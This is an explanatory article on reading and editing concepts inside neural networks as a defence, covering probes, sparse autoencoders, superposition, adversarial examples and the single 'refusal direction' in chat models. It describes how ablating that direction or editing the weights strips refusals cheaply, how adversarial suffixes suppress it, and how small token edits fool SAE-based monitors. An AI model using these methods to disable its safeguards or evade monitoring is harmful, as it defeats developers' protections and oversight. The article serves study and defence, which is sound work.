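# Defending language and image models through their internal concepts, and where the defences fall short

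## How concepts are read and changed inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training on examples sets the numbers that govern those steps, called weights. An image classifier turns pixels into a label, while a language model reads text and predicts what comes next. Developers train language models further to turn them into chat assistants that follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Between input and output, both kinds of network compute many intermediate numbers. Researchers can record those numbers, look for patterns in them that go with a concept such as "this picture contains text" or "this request is harmful", and change the patterns while the network runs. Several defences against deliberate attack depend on doing this well.

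Attacks on image models usually take the form of an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described small, worst-case changes that lead a network to give a wrong answer with high confidence. In the standard example, GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the mid-2010s, correctly labels a photograph of a panda but labels a slightly altered copy "gibbon" with high confidence (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). The alteration is smaller than 1/255 of a pixel's range, too faint for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store (*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 2018). A deliberate change that people can easily see also counts as adversarial if it fools the model. The weakness has outlasted GoogLeNet,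 and researchers were still analysing it in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

The counterpart for language models is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Suppose a bookshop trains its chat assistant not to give away the endings of detective novels. The assistant refuses to tell one customer who the murderer is, but another customer gets the name with a jailbreak that words the question differently. Real jailbreaks involve more harmful requests, but they also work because the model can produce the answer and its training to refuse fails on some inputs.

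### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

A network computes in layers, each of which works on the output of earlier layers. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one input. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate activation for each token at each layer. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and nearly every method for reading or changing concepts uses geometry in that space.

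Current language models are mostly transformers, and a transformer has a feature that makes this geometry convenient. Each token carries a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the update at layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

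$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$. The attention step (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP step, a small network, transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps only add to the stream, so the stream at layer 20 is the token's starting vector plus everything that layers 1 to 20 have added. A pattern added at layer 10 can therefore persist until a later step cancels it. For the same reason, editing the stream at layer 10 changes the input to every later layer.

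### Concepts as directions

Most of the tools assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Under this hypothesis, the further an activation extends along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present, and pushing the activation along the direction changes the network's behaviour accordingly. An early sign came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), repeats this example.

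Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) turned the idea into a procedure for image models in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They took pictures of striped things and random pictures, recorded the activations of both at one layer, and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept direction for "striped". They then measured how the network's score for "zebra" changes when an activation moves a tiny step along that direction, and reported the share of zebra pictures for which the score rises. Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, yields some direction, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times, with fresh random pictures and kept only concepts whose results stayed consistent.

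Treating concepts as directions has several limitations, which also affect defences built on directions. Under the strong version of the hypothesis, every concept is a direction, while under the weak version only some are. Barez and colleagues list many counterexamples to the strong version, including concepts that lie along curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces, and they regard the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings. They also caution that a direction that controls a behaviour may not be the only internal structure that does, which matters for safety. In addition, networks seem to store more features than a layer has dimensions (superposition), so directions overlap.

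### Five tools, and an example in two dimensions

Difference-in-means computes a vector from two contrasting sets of inputs. It runs the network on both sets, averages each set's activations at a chosen layer and token, and subtracts one average from the other. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the average activation is (3, 1) over harmful requests and (1, 1) over harmless requests, the difference is (2, 0). Dividing this vector by its length, 2, gives the unit vector (1, 0), which has the same direction but length one.

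A new prompt's score is the dot product of its activation and the unit vector, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. A prompt with activation (2.6, 0.4) scores 2.6, which is closer to the harmful average of 3 than to the harmless average of 1.

The method takes little compute, but any difference between the two sets ends up in the vector, including unwanted ones. Kim and colleagues saw the same weakness in directions built with a classifier. When they used a direction built from pictures of chief executives to sort photographs of stripes, the top three were pinstripes. A "harmful request" direction could likewise pick up the length or tone of the harmful examples.

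A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's labelled activations to predict labels for new ones. A linear probe computes $w^\top h + b$, where the weights $w$ define a direction and $b$ sets the cut-off. In the example, $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -2$ put the harmful average at +1, the harmless average at −1 and the new prompt at +0.6, which counts as harmful. But $w = (1, 0.2)$ and $b = -2.2$ classify all three points the same way using a different direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy with different directions, so accuracy alone doesn't show which of them, if any, the network uses.

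A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that takes in an activation and rewrites it as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Its encoder turns the activation $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $z$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder $D$ adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild $h$. Training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

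The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The active features come without names, so a person or another model must look at the inputs that activate a feature most and guess what it stands for. Training can also go wrong when features duplicate one another, or when a specific feature absorbs a general one, which then fails to fire when it should.

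The remaining two tools change activations. Steering takes in an activation and a direction and gives out a shifted activation:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

with $v$ the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. Adding the full difference (2, 0) moves the example prompt from (2.6, 0.4) to (4.6, 0.4). Subtracting it gives (0.6, 0.4).

Directional ablation sets the part of an activation that lies along a direction to zero. With $\hat{r}$ as the unit vector, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write it as

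$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x$$

The method computes the score, multiplies the unit vector by it, and subtracts the result. This moves the example prompt from (2.6, 0.4) to (0, 0.4). The second coordinate stays the same because the method doesn't change anything the network stores at right angles to the direction, which is what makes it attractive.

Steering moved the prompt to 4.6, well past the harmful average of 3, and ablation moved it to 0, below the harmless average of 1. Both edits can produce activations that the network's ordinary inputs rarely or never produce, which is one reason an edit's side effects have to be measured and can't be inferred from the geometry. The two edits also differ in scope. Arditi and colleagues used them to find the refusal direction (removing it suppresses refusal, and adding it causes refusal). They added the vector at a single layer but ablated it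 at every layer and every token, so that no later layer could write it back.

### Representation engineering

Most of these operations existed before 2023, when Zou, Phan and colleagues gathered them into a research programme in *Representation Engineering*. They divided the programme into reading, which locates a concept in the activations, and control, which changes it. They contrasted this approach with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network from the bottom up, starting with neurons and their connections. They proposed that whole patterns of activation are a better unit for studying concepts such as honesty, much as some neuroscientists study populations of neurons rather than single cells.

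Their standard method for reading a concept is to prompt a language model to consider how much of that concept is in a short text, record the activation at the last token, and take differences between pairs of these activations. The "reading vector" is the direction along which those differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 example texts are typically enough to find it. They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Three sizes of Llama-2-Chat averaged 32.3% under standard scoring, which takes the answer the model rates most probable. When a reading vector for truthfulness was used to score the same answers, the averages were between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on the example texts.

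Zou and colleagues concluded that the models often knowingly gave answers at odds with an internal concept of truth. This is a strong interpretation of their results, which show that a direction in the activations separates true answers from false ones better than the models' output probabilities do. They also shifted the activations towards honesty, which raised accuracy on the same test by 18.1 percentage points over the unaltered model. These results come from 2023 models and are now dated, but the paper's vocabulary has lasted, as has its warning that what works for reading a concept may not work for controlling it. Much of the work since then has tried to find out how often a method succeeds at one but not the other.

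### A concept that can be read and a concept that causes behaviour

A probe's high accuracy in detecting harmful requests does not show whether the information it detects affects the model's refusals. That information may be left over from earlier processing, still present in the activations but with no influence on later computation.

Researchers can distinguish the two cases by intervening on the activations. Removing the direction and checking whether the behaviour disappears tests whether the direction is necessary. Adding it to activations that lack it and checking whether the behaviour appears tests whether it is sufficient. A comparison with random directions or features helps to rule out that any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Neither test is conclusive. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged behaviour after a removal does not prove the information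 was unused, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere, and that adding a direction may produce the behaviour by disturbing several features at once.

Walsh and Barkett's *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a direction that could be used to read a concept inside a model but not to control the related behaviour. The concept comes from behavioural economics, which has found that people take different risks after a loss on paper than after a loss they have settled. From 756 matched pairs of prompts, Walsh and Barkett computed a difference-in-means direction for "settled" against "on paper" at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. The direction also separated new prompts, including pairs written by a different language model. They then steered along it while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the wager was zero at every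 strength and in both directions. The mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whichever way they steered, whereas a direction that controlled the wager should raise it one way and lower it the other. The study tested one concept at one layer of one model, and each comparison lost about a quarter of the 648 prompts because they lacked usable answers. It shows that a concept can be readable without controlling behaviour, but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

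One experiment suggests that a single probe can combine features that strongly affect a model's answers with features that mainly affect the probe's own reading. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to break down the direction of a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 2024 model. They ranked the resulting features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing these shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the team chose features using half of the data and tested them on the other half, the difference shrank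 to 12.2% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only features. The probe-only features shifted the probe's reading far more than the shared features did. This is a problem for defenders, because a detector's score can change a lot while the model's behaviour stays mostly the same.

Location also matters. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that handles text, sound and images, probes read a concept best at layer 27, but steering worked best at layer 20. The common practice of steering at the layer with the most accurate probe would have missed the best layer by seven. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a probe can read the count from the objects' activations, but swapping those activations no longer affects the answer. In the middle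 layers, swapping them changes the answer even though probes recover little, so a weak probe doesn't prove that a location is unimportant.

Part of the problem comes from how people fit probes, and that part looks fixable. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) recommends choosing a probe's regularisation, the penalty that keeps its weights small, by how well the resulting direction performs under intervention. Probes chosen this way were largely faithful to what the network used.

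### Access, attacks and measures

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, as a customer of a chat service does, while one with white-box access also has its weights and activations. All five tools above need white-box access to the model they are applied to. A company that runs its own model always has this access, as does anyone who downloads a model with public weights.

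An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence. Stopping a collection of old jailbreaks does not show whether a defence can withstand adaptive attacks, because the people who wrote those jailbreaks did not know about it.

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden result. A judge, often another language model, decides what counts as success, so rates from different studies are hard to compare unless the judge and the set of requests are the same. Defences can also mishandle harmless inputs. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector wrongly flags, and over-refusal is a model's refusal of a harmless request. Even a detector with a false positive rate of 1% will flag 10,000 of every million harmless messages.

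A detector usually gives each input a score, and its operator sets the threshold above which it raises an alarm. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose two attacks score 2.6 and 3.1 and two harmless prompts score 0.8 and 2.8. The attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. With a threshold of 2, the detector catches both attacks but also flags one of the two harmless prompts. With a threshold of 3, it flags neither harmless prompt but misses one attack. A detector with a high AUROC can therefore still miss many attacks when its threshold is set for the very low false positive rate that a busy service needs.

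### Detect, correct, train

Defenders put these tools to three uses. One is detection, which reads the network's activations without changing them. A probe or a concept direction scores each input, and a high score triggers a block, a warning or a closer look. This works even if the direction has no causal effect, as long as it correlates with the attack. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", models with a planted behaviour that a hidden trigger sets off. The experimenters built a direction using only "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and it detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. The planted behaviour changed the activations so much that many directions would have detected it, so the result provides little evidence about subtler attacks or attackers who try to keep the score down.

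Correction changes activations while the model runs, by steering towards a safe concept or ablating a misleading one. A direction that only correlates with the behaviour is useless for this, because the edit has to change the output. The edit also has to leave everything else unchanged, which is difficult because features overlap. Bartoszcze and colleagues warn that an edit to one concept can alter others and reduce a model's general ability, and that several edits made together may amplify or cancel one another.

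Developers can also train the network, adjusting its weights until it produces the activations they want, instead of editing every activation at run time. In 2023, Zou and colleagues set a target by adding a multiple of a concept direction to the original activation, then trained small add-on matrices until the network's own activations came close to that target. Developers can then merge the matrices into the weights, so the altered model needs no more computation to run than the original.

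## Why small input changes disturb internal concepts

Detection, correction and training all work best when a reading along a concept direction reflects that concept and little else. Superposition makes this hard to guarantee. A layer with *m* dimensions has room for only *m* mutually perpendicular directions, so if it stores more than *m* features, some of their directions must overlap. A reading of one feature then also includes part of every overlapping feature that is active on the same input. Researchers call this interference.

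Networks can usually tolerate interference because most features are rare. Few texts mention any particular person, and few patches of a photograph contain a dog's head. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition*, rare features seldom occur together, and a later nonlinear step can filter out small amounts of interference. Spaces with many dimensions also have room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. But training fits this arrangement to ordinary inputs, and an attacker can supply unusual ones.

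### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features as unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = (-0.5, 0.87), \quad v_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$$

The dot product of any two of the feature directions is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, its reading is 1. If only the second is active, also at strength 1, the first feature's reading should be 0 but is −0.5. ReLU, a common nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with zero, corrects this error.

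The arrangement fails when all three features are active at strength 1. The first feature's reading is then

$$1 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$$

The feature is fully present, but activating the other two has cancelled its reading. The three vectors add up to (0, 0), which is also the activation for an input with none of the features, so no later step can distinguish the two inputs. This triangle is still the best arrangement in Elhage and colleagues' models for three equally important and equally rare features, because the three seldom occur together.

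How much of a feature can be recovered also depends on whether the method of reading it is linear, as linear probes and concept directions are. Two rare features can share a single dimension if one takes the positive end and the other the negative end. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and evidence, notes that a ReLU reader recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while any purely linear reader misses at least half of each feature's variance.

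### From three features to a thousand

With more features, the reading of feature $j$ from an activation $h$ is

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_j^\top v_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The first term is the feature itself and the sum is interference. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that a network can learn a negative offset that suppresses ordinary interference, but this works only while the sum stays small.

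An attacker can greatly change a target feature's reading by making many tiny changes to features that overlap with it. Suppose 1,000 features each overlap the target by 0.05, and the attacker shifts each one by 0.02 in the direction that moves the reading the desired way. Each shift contributes 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, so together they move the reading by 1, as much as switching the target fully on or off. If the shifts had random signs, most would cancel and the reading would typically move by only about 0.03. This is why a network can work correctly under random noise and still fail under a deliberate change of the same size.

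The attack's apparent size depends on how it is measured. No feature changes by more than 0.02, but if each feature is a separate input, the whole change has a Euclidean length of 0.02 × √1000, or about 0.63. Changing the target directly would take a change of length 1.

### The 2022 toy models

Elhage and colleagues used very small networks to test whether vulnerability grows with superposition. Each network compresses a list of artificial features $x$ into fewer numbers, $h = Wx$, and approximates the list as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. The researchers generate the features themselves, so they know exactly what each network should store, which they wouldn't know for a real network.

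One experiment controlled superposition by changing how often features were active. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were always active stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

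The matrix $W^\top W$ shows where the weakness comes from. Without superposition, the row for the first feature is (1, 0, 0, …), so only that feature's own input affects its output. With superposition, the row becomes something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and each small ε lets an attacker affect that output through another input. The team limited attacks to a tenth of the average input's length, calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights, and kept the most damaging one. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

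It is unclear how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in real networks, since other theories explain them without it. In toy networks, training on attacked inputs reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks as large as 80% of the input's length.

### Which way the cause runs

Gorton and Lewis used the same kind of toy network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, to test cause and effect between superposition and vulnerability in both directions. They first trained 30 networks on data with different levels of feature rarity. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where features settled into opposite pairs. Changing feature rarity also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis expected this to make networks trained on rarer features look safer, which would hide the effect.

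To test the other direction, researchers trained networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, a method known as adversarial training. These networks became less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinarily trained network had about twice as much average interference as the adversarially trained one.

Gorton and Lewis had no way to set the amount of superposition in a real network, so in ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They fitted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the activations of versions that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. The more robust the version, the more accurately an SAE with a fixed number of active features reconstructed its activations. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and said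 they could think of no other change that would improve the reconstruction.

That inference is weaker than the toy result, because SAE error is an indirect measure of superposition. Shi and colleagues object that the experiment didn't test other influences on the error. They also describe a 2025 study in which Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features from how evenly activity spreads across an SAE's features. Under adversarial training, that estimate fell on complex tasks or in small networks, but rose on simple tasks in networks with spare capacity. If the estimate is sound, making a network more robust doesn't always reduce its number of features.

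Gorton and Lewis also counted the SAE features that attacked photographs activate. In ResNet18's last stage, a strong multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work through many overlapping features. A simpler one-step attack raised it only to 128.

### Interference in classifiers

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested whether the overlaps between a network's features predict the exact form of a successful attack. Their artificial inputs contain pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because adding up the evidence gives the correct label, the team could confirm that an attack had changed the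 network's answer but not the correct one.

If $W_e$ maps the input into the narrow layer and $w_c$ is the direction for class $c$, the most efficient small change for raising class $k$ over class $j$ is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

An attack that pushes an input from class $j$ to class $k$ changes the evidence for each class in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and $w_k - w_j$, the difference between the directions for $k$ and $j$. Suppose the directions for classes 1 and 2 are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so an attack from class 1 to class 2 has the difference (−1, 1). If class 3 points along (1, 1), its overlap with this difference is zero, and the attack doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 points along (1, −1) instead, the overlap is large and the evidence changes heavily. Both arrangements store three classes in two dimensions, so the effect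 of an attack depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

Attacks found by a standard search closely matched the change the formula predicted. Their average cosine similarity to it was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction and random directions score about 0. Overlap also helped explain why some attacks work on a second, separately trained network. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, the networks arranged their features differently and 5% of attacks transferred, but 98% transferred when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. In a layer with as many dimensions as classes, the overlaps disappeared and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

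The team then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they measured how each attack affected the classes it wasn't aimed at, and compared this with the overlaps between class directions. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

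One result from these classifiers fits the theory less well. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy on unaltered photographs rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, and accuracy on blurred and noisy photographs also improved. Stevinson and colleagues use this contrast to argue that the vulnerability isn't just a result of low capacity. The result also shows that removing most of the overlap in the last layer does little to protect a real classifier. The remaining weakness could come from interference in earlier layers or from something else. The team claims only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, and accepts that it may not be necessary.

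### Fragile features

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed an influential explanation that doesn't mention superposition. They argued that image classifiers rely partly on patterns that predict the label well in ordinary data but are easily disrupted by small changes. For example, a faint texture might help separate cats from dogs in every photograph a network has seen, even though a slight alteration can erase or imitate it. If so, the fragility comes from the data, and even a network with plenty of dimensions could learn the texture.

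One experiment supports the idea that attacks contain useful information. Researchers altered images to make a classifier give wrong labels, then trained a new classifier on the altered images with those wrong labels. The new classifier still worked on ordinary images. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition can explain this too, because an attack that works through interference is made of features that are useful elsewhere.

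Both accounts therefore treat attacks as changes to information the network uses, and both suggest that a network must give up some of that information to become robust. They differ on what makes a feature fragile. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust or brittle, depending on whether its direction is at right angles to the directions that decide the answer or overlaps them. On the other account, a weak signal is fragile however the network stores it.

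*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer to store. Elimadi gave a toy network 30 strong features with a maximum value of 6 and 70 weak ones with a maximum value of 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of feature rarity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels.

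The match is exact, but the design makes it likely. Attacks could be a tenth as long as the average input. With these settings, that is roughly 1 unit, or about five times the largest value a weak feature could take. Elimadi also chose levels of rarity at which adversarial training was already known to drop more features. The experiment shows that the two accounts can fit together in a toy network, but not that real classifiers lose superposition for this reason.

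### What overlap does to a concept detector

The main consequence for defenders is that features unrelated to a concept can change its reading. The harmful prompt in the earlier example scored 2.6 against a threshold of 2. If 1,000 features each overlap the "harmful request" direction by 0.05, shifting each one by just over 0.012 would bring the score below the threshold. Those features might track the topic, the language or the punctuation, so the request could still be just as harmful. Shifts in the opposite direction would make the detector flag a harmless message. Testing the detector on ordinary messages wouldn't reveal the problem, because they rarely combine features in this way.

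The evidence for this mechanism in large language models is much less direct. Superposition is plausible there. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. But they call the relevance of their findings to larger models a conjecture, and Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved how common the mechanism is in deep networks generally. Text also limits the attacker, who must change whole tokens rather than adjust pixels by tiny amounts. Each token change shifts many features at once, by amounts the attacker can't set separately.

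Attackers can disturb some concept readings in language models with very small edits. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs attached to Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, all from 2024, using white-box attacks that replaced or added one token. In one case, replacing a single token doubled the overlap between the SAE features that two unrelated texts activated. In most scenarios, such edits could manipulate the SAE's reading without notably changing the model's own activations. That makes the SAE a risky monitor, but the experiment doesn't show whether superposition in the language model is responsible. The sensitivity may come from how the SAE converts activations into features. If so, a probe that reads the activations directly might be harder to manipulate.

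## The single direction behind refusal

A single direction in a model's activations strongly influences whether it refuses a request, unlike some concepts that a probe can read from the activations but that have no effect on what the model does. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models from 2023 and 2024. Removing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Those models are now outdated, but researchers still use the method to study refusal in newer ones.

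The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. Some had been taught to refuse by training on example answers, and others by training on preferences between answers. The result therefore doesn't depend on one company's training method.

### How the team chose a direction

The team started with 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones, such as a request for two benefits of going to college. Chat software puts each request in a template whose marker tokens show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. The team recorded activations at the markers after the request, when the model has processed the whole request but hasn't started to answer. They then computed a difference-in-means vector for each layer and each marker, so a model with 32 layers and five such markers would yield 160 candidates.

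To choose among the candidate directions, the team used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They picked the one whose removal reduced refusal most, as long as adding it caused refusal and removing it barely changed the model's output on harmless requests. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction may simply represent the first word of a refusal, such as the "I" in "I cannot". Removing such a direction would stop the model from writing the word but reveal little about why it refuses. A later check supports the choice, because an altered Llama-3 8B could still repeat a stock refusal sentence when asked, which means the edit hadn't just blocked the words.

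The team tested the direction on requests they had not used to select it. They had selected it for doing well at both tasks, so good results on the selection requests would prove little.

### Removal and addition

The removal test used 100 harmful requests on subjects such as fraud, malware and disinformation. The team scored each answer twice, once by checking for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and once with Llama Guard 2, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The two scores can disagree. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an altered Llama-3 70B explained why it is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. An altered Qwen 72B opened one answer with a stock refusal but then gave harmful information.

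In Llama-3 8B, removing the direction cut the refusal rate from 95% to 1%. The share of answers that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe fell from 97% to 15%. The other models also refused far less and produced more unsafe answers.

For the addition test, the team added the direction while the models were given 100 harmless requests. Models that normally answer such requests refused them. Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous, and it described a list of present continuous verbs as illegal and unethical.

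Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, a claim that requires both tests. Removing the direction would stop refusal even if the direction only made refusal possible without causing it, and adding it would not show whether the models normally use it.

"Necessary" here means that refusal largely disappeared without this direction, in these models and on these requests. Other directions could still matter, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that they do.

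### Side effects

The causal argument also depends on the altered models still working, because a model that produces gibberish doesn't refuse anything. The team tested each model before and after removing the direction, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Scores fell by less than 1% on average, and most differences were too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, whose score dropped from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

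These side effects depend on the editing method. Subtracting the full vector at one layer suppressed refusal about as well as directional ablation but did more damage to ordinary text. The earlier two-dimensional example shows why. Subtracting the difference, (2, 0), moves the harmful average from (3, 1) to the harmless one at (1, 1), but it also moves the harmless average to (−1, 1), where ordinary inputs rarely fall. Ablation moves both averages to (0, 1), which is closer to where harmless requests started. In Llama-3 8B, the error in predicting the model's own normal answers to harmless requests rose from 0.195 to 0.213 after ablation and to 0.441 after subtraction.

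TruthfulQA was the only test on which all 13 models got worse, with scores falling by between 1.0 percentage point (Llama-2 70B) and 5.9 points (Yi 6B). Asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B replied that there is no evidence for this, while the altered one suggested reasons for a cover-up. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that chat models refuse. The direction may also help a model reject false premises, in which case removing it affects more than refusal.

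### What the direction stands for

The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of editing the direction. Arditi and colleagues say that its meaning is unclear and that it could stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing that people have a word for. Their method can't settle the matter because it compares the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. A well-trained chat model refuses nearly all the harmful requests and answers nearly all the harmless ones, so the averages differ in both harmfulness and refusal.

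A base model is a model before chat training, and it continues text without refusing harmful requests. The team took the directions from four chat models and measured them in the corresponding base models. Harmful requests already scored high along the direction and harmless ones low. In a base model, the direction probably represents something about the request rather than a decision to refuse, and chat training probably then connects it to refusal. Gemma's claim that yoga is dangerous would fit that account, but Gemma could also have been repeating the usual wording of its refusals.

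### Permanent removal and the system prompt

Someone who has a model's weights can make the change permanent by editing them, instead of intervening each time the model runs. Arditi and colleagues show that this edit is mathematically equivalent to ablation at run time. They estimate that it costs less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters.

The researchers tested altered models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark for attacks on language models. HarmBench's rules require each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. People who run their own copy of a model can leave this prompt out, so the researchers tested the altered models with and without it. The figures are attack success rates.

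| Model | Original, default prompt | Altered, default prompt | Altered, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The default system prompt made a large difference to Llama-2 but little to Qwen. The prompts' wording alone doesn't seem to explain this. Llama-2's prompt tells the model at length to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only tells it to be a helpful assistant, but giving Llama-2's prompt to the altered Qwen 7B only lowered the attack success rate from 79.2% to 75.5%. Across 12 system prompts, the attack success rate averaged 30.0% for the altered Llama-2 7B (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% for the altered Qwen 7B (standard deviation 5.9 points). Llama-2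 seems to follow system prompts more closely in general, although the team says a proper explanation needs more study.

The Llama-2 results also qualify the claim that refusal depends on this direction. With its safety instructions in place, an altered Llama-2 70B still produced no harmful content for over 95% of the requests. Either written instructions can make the model refuse without the direction, or its answers were too poor to count as harmful. The success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

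### What one adversarial suffix does

A prompt can also reduce a model's activation along the refusal direction, without anyone editing the model. An adversarial suffix is a string of apparent nonsense that, when added to the end of a harmful request, makes a model more likely to comply. Arditi and colleagues studied one such suffix in Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their models.

The experiment used 128 harmful requests in three versions: unchanged, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The activation at the last token aligned closely with the refusal direction for the unchanged requests and for those with random strings. With the suffix, the alignment fell to about the level of harmless requests.

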